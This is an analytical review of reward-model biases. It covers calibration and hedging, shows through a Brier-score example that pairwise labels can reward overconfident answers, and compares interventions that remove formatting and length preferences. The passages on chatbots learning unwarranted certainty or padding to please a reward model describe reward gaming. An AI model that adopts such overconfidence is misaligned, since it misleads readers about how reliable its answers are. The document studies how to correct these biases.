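Someone can ask why any given standard is the right one. If the annotators preferred the short answer, perhaps we should trust them because they read carefully. We can then ask what careful readers notice that makes an answer better, and whatever they name will also need a defence. There are at least three ways to respond to this regress.

Almost everyone agrees that a wrong answer in bold type shouldn't beat a right answer in plain text, so in practice a developer can use a benchmark of such pairs without defending it further. But people who agree about these pairs may still disagree about other cases, such as whether bold type improves a right answer.

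Another response is to test the standard against outcomes. For example, a school could give some pupils the long explanation and others the short one, then test them all a week later. If both groups did equally well, anyone who defended the long explanation as better teaching would have to reconsider. But someone has to choose which outcome to measure. Long explanations might raise test scores and also put pupils off mathematics, and the test results can't show which matters more. Testing can still help, because people who disagree about the ideal length of an explanation will often agree that pupils should learn to multiply.

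Finally, one can accept a verdict that nobody can justify any further. Someone may hold that a true answer to a factual question is better than a false one without being able to say why truth matters. This doesn't violate Zangwill's Because Constraint, since the person names the feature that makes the answer better. An annotator who insists that long answers are simply better could defend that verdict the same way. But we could drop the preference for long answers and change very little else in our view of good answers, while dropping the preference for true ones would force us to revise nearly all of it. This gives us more reason to trust the preference for true answers, though it doesn't prove either verdict.

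### When a hedge is padding

Undisputed cases are a good enough standard for formatting in mathematics, but they are much less helpful for expressed uncertainty. A hedge only delays the answer in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think 17 times 6 is 102", at least if the writer can multiply reliably, but it could save a life in "This is probably a field mushroom, but a poisonous species looks very similar."

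The difference is calibration. A writer is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence are true, and likewise for other levels of confidence. Suppose that chatbots A and B each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. A hedges every answer, so its hedges don't help the reader identify the wrong ones. B hedges 25 answers, including 18 of the wrong ones. B is therefore wrong in 72% of its hedged answers and less than 3% of the others. A reader who saw one hedged answer from each chatbot couldn't tell which hedge was informative.

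Labels on pairs of answers can reward overconfidence even if every annotator knows the truth. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right, and can either state its answer as certain or say it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
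|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The calibrated answer has the lower average penalty. But an annotator who knows the truth and always picks the answer with the lower penalty will choose the certain answer 70% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would fit these choices best by scoring certain answers log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than calibrated ones.

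This preference is not a bias when judged by the labels, because no model without knowledge of the truth could predict them better, but it is a bias when judged by the average penalty. The Brier score also depends on a choice to give a mistake about a mushroom the same weight as a mistake about a film's release date.

Liu and colleagues' method, BiasReducer, covers seven attributes, including confidence and hedging. It identifies hedging from the wording alone, which can't show whether the writer had reason to be unsure. One of its test sets, JudgeBiasBench, also lists concreteness among the superficial qualities that can bias a judge, although a concrete example often makes an explanation useful.

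### Removing formatting features

If a named feature is both a cause of high scores and a bad reason for them, removing it should make a reward model better. *SteerRM* (March 2026) tests this on features for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses, each pair using the same words once with the markup and once without. The researchers looked for SAE features that were consistently stronger in the formatted versions, chose the top ten for each of six reward models, and set them to zero.

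They measured the result on RM-Bench, a benchmark in three parts. In the Easy part the right answer has the more elaborate formatting, in the Hard part the wrong answer does, and in the Normal part both answers have the same formatting. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own ten features (average of six models) | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
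| The Skywork model's ten features, applied to the Tulu model | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 |
| Average formatting difference subtracted from Skywork's activations | −68.1 | −20.9 | +34.2 |

Accuracy drops on the Easy part because formatting no longer gives away the right answer there, so the drop doesn't really reflect lost ability. The Normal part is the best measure of lost ability, and accuracy there falls only slightly when each model's own features are removed. But the models still rely heavily on style. They were about 42 points more accurate on the Easy part than on the Hard part before the edit, and about 30 points more accurate after it. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences other than Markdown, such as length.

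The last two rows show why a gain on the Hard part proves little by itself. After the subtraction, Skywork got 81.5% of the Hard pairs right but only 20.8% of the Easy ones, so it now strongly preferred plain text. Subtracting Skywork's features also lowered the Tulu model's accuracy by 10 points on the Normal part, where formatting can't favour either answer. *SteerRM* suggests that these features also carried signals that the Tulu model used to assess clarity or structure. If so, "Markdown" correctly names what activates the features but leaves out part of what the Tulu model uses them for.

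The explanation is well supported for each model's own features, because the pairs used to find them differ only in markup. Inspecting individual features also supports it. GPT-4o-mini describes one as sections that highlight key attributes of items, but the printed examples all contain the double asterisks that mark bold text. The size of the effect is less certain. The method replaces activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and this alone shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer. To isolate the effect of the ten features, one would have to compare the edited model with a reconstruction that leaves them in, rather than with the original model.

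### Neurons that track length

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida edited individual neurons. They measured five attributes in 500 examples: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. They found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each attribute and fixed them at their median values. In principle, those neurons could then no longer cause two responses to score differently.

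They tested two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. They also used the models' scores to choose training data for two chatbots, then measured how often a judge model ranked each chatbot's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the edit.

| | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 89.0 → 89.1 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
| Top-scoring response longer than the lowest-scoring one | 54.9 → 51.7 | 63.2 → 63.4 |
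| Win rate of the Llama chatbot | 47.5 → 50.1 | 49.7 → 51.2 |
| Win rate of the Gemma chatbot | 57.2 → 56.6 | 58.6 → 60.5 |

The edit affected 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed, rising by 0.6 points for GRM and falling by 0.1 points for FsfairX.

Both chatbots won more often after FsfairX was edited, but FsfairX's preference for longer responses didn't fall, and its preference for bold text rose slightly. The chatbots' improvement therefore can't be explained by the removal of these preferences. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that they edited too few neurons in FsfairX to change its preferences much, which makes the higher win rates harder to explain. With GRM, the preference for length did fall, but only one of the two chatbots won more often. Win rates adjusted for length rose in all four cases, so the edit may well be useful, but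 these results don't confirm that the neurons' names are right.

Shinoda and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction, which subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. For FsfairX, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 points, far more than the neuron edit did. The penalty lowered the Llama chatbot's win rate from 49.7% to 46.9% but raised the length-adjusted rate from 37.8% to 44.0%. Whether it removed a bias or damaged a good preference depends on which figure one takes as the standard. The researchers acknowledge that the judge used for the win rates may have similar biases.

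### Editing the output weights

BiasReducer (September 2026) leaves the activations alone and changes only the output weights w. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues find the direction C in the final vector h that varies most closely with the attribute's learned feature. The edited score is

r' = r − λ (w · C)(C · h) / (C · C),

where λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, the score no longer varies linearly with that feature on the data used to find C. Like the corrections that Fein and colleagues made, this can't treat a well-founded hedge differently from an empty one with the same C · h.

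The method ranks the attributes for each new dataset without seeing the labels, then combines up to four edits. Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3 points on the Hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Liu and colleagues chose the strongest edits that lowered accuracy on ordinary held-out preference data by no more than 2 points.

The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, where the models' average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The set consists of 1,000 human votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown, so the gain shows that the edits weakened a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. Because the set contains no pairs where people preferred the longer answer, we can't tell from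 it whether the edits also removed a preference for useful detail.

A test with chatbots is somewhat reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained each of two chatbots twice, once on a reward model's original scores and once on its edited scores, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results. With the edited scores, both chatbots wrote shorter answers with less unnecessary text. Answer quality on a ten-point scale rose from 4.29 to 4.53 for one chatbot and stayed practically the same for the other (4.02 and 4.01).

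An edit can evidently weaken an unwanted preference even when the feature behind it is misnamed. In the full method, the correlation between a feature and the attribute it is named after averages 0.55. When Liu and colleagues trained a version without the part of the objective that ties features to measured attributes, the correlation dropped to 0.17, but edits based on these features still raised accuracy by 7.1, 13.7 and 2.8 points on the three test sets. The method also ranked sycophancy as the most important attribute for a Skywork model on the Hard part of RM-Bench, and making only the top-ranked edit raised accuracy by 4.4 points. But those pairs test whether style outweighs correctness, not whether an answer agrees with the user.

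### Training on good features instead

CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), trains a reward model without removing any named feature. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists attributes that make an answer to the given question good, such as factuality and relevance. Each rewrite of an answer then changes one of these attributes. With these rewrites and the tied pairs for unrelated questions, developers don't have to guess which bad features a model might pick up, but they have to trust Gemini's list of good ones.

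With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. Much of the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell by one point. RRM, an existing method for making reward models robust, reached 83.5% overall but did better than CROME on the harder chat questions, 69.2% to 65.8%.

As with He and colleagues' retraining, these figures support the method more than they support any particular attribute on the list. The source of the list also made some difference. A version of the model that compares two answers directly reached 87.8% accuracy with Gemini's attributes and rewrites, and about 85% with those from a smaller model, Gemma 3. Both were well above the roughly 81% reached with ordinary training.

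RewardBench's labels don't come from Gemini's list, so the improvement shows that the two standards largely agree, which gives each of them some support. That support would be stronger if we knew they didn't share mistakes, but a language model trained on human writing may have picked up the same tastes as the people who chose the labels.
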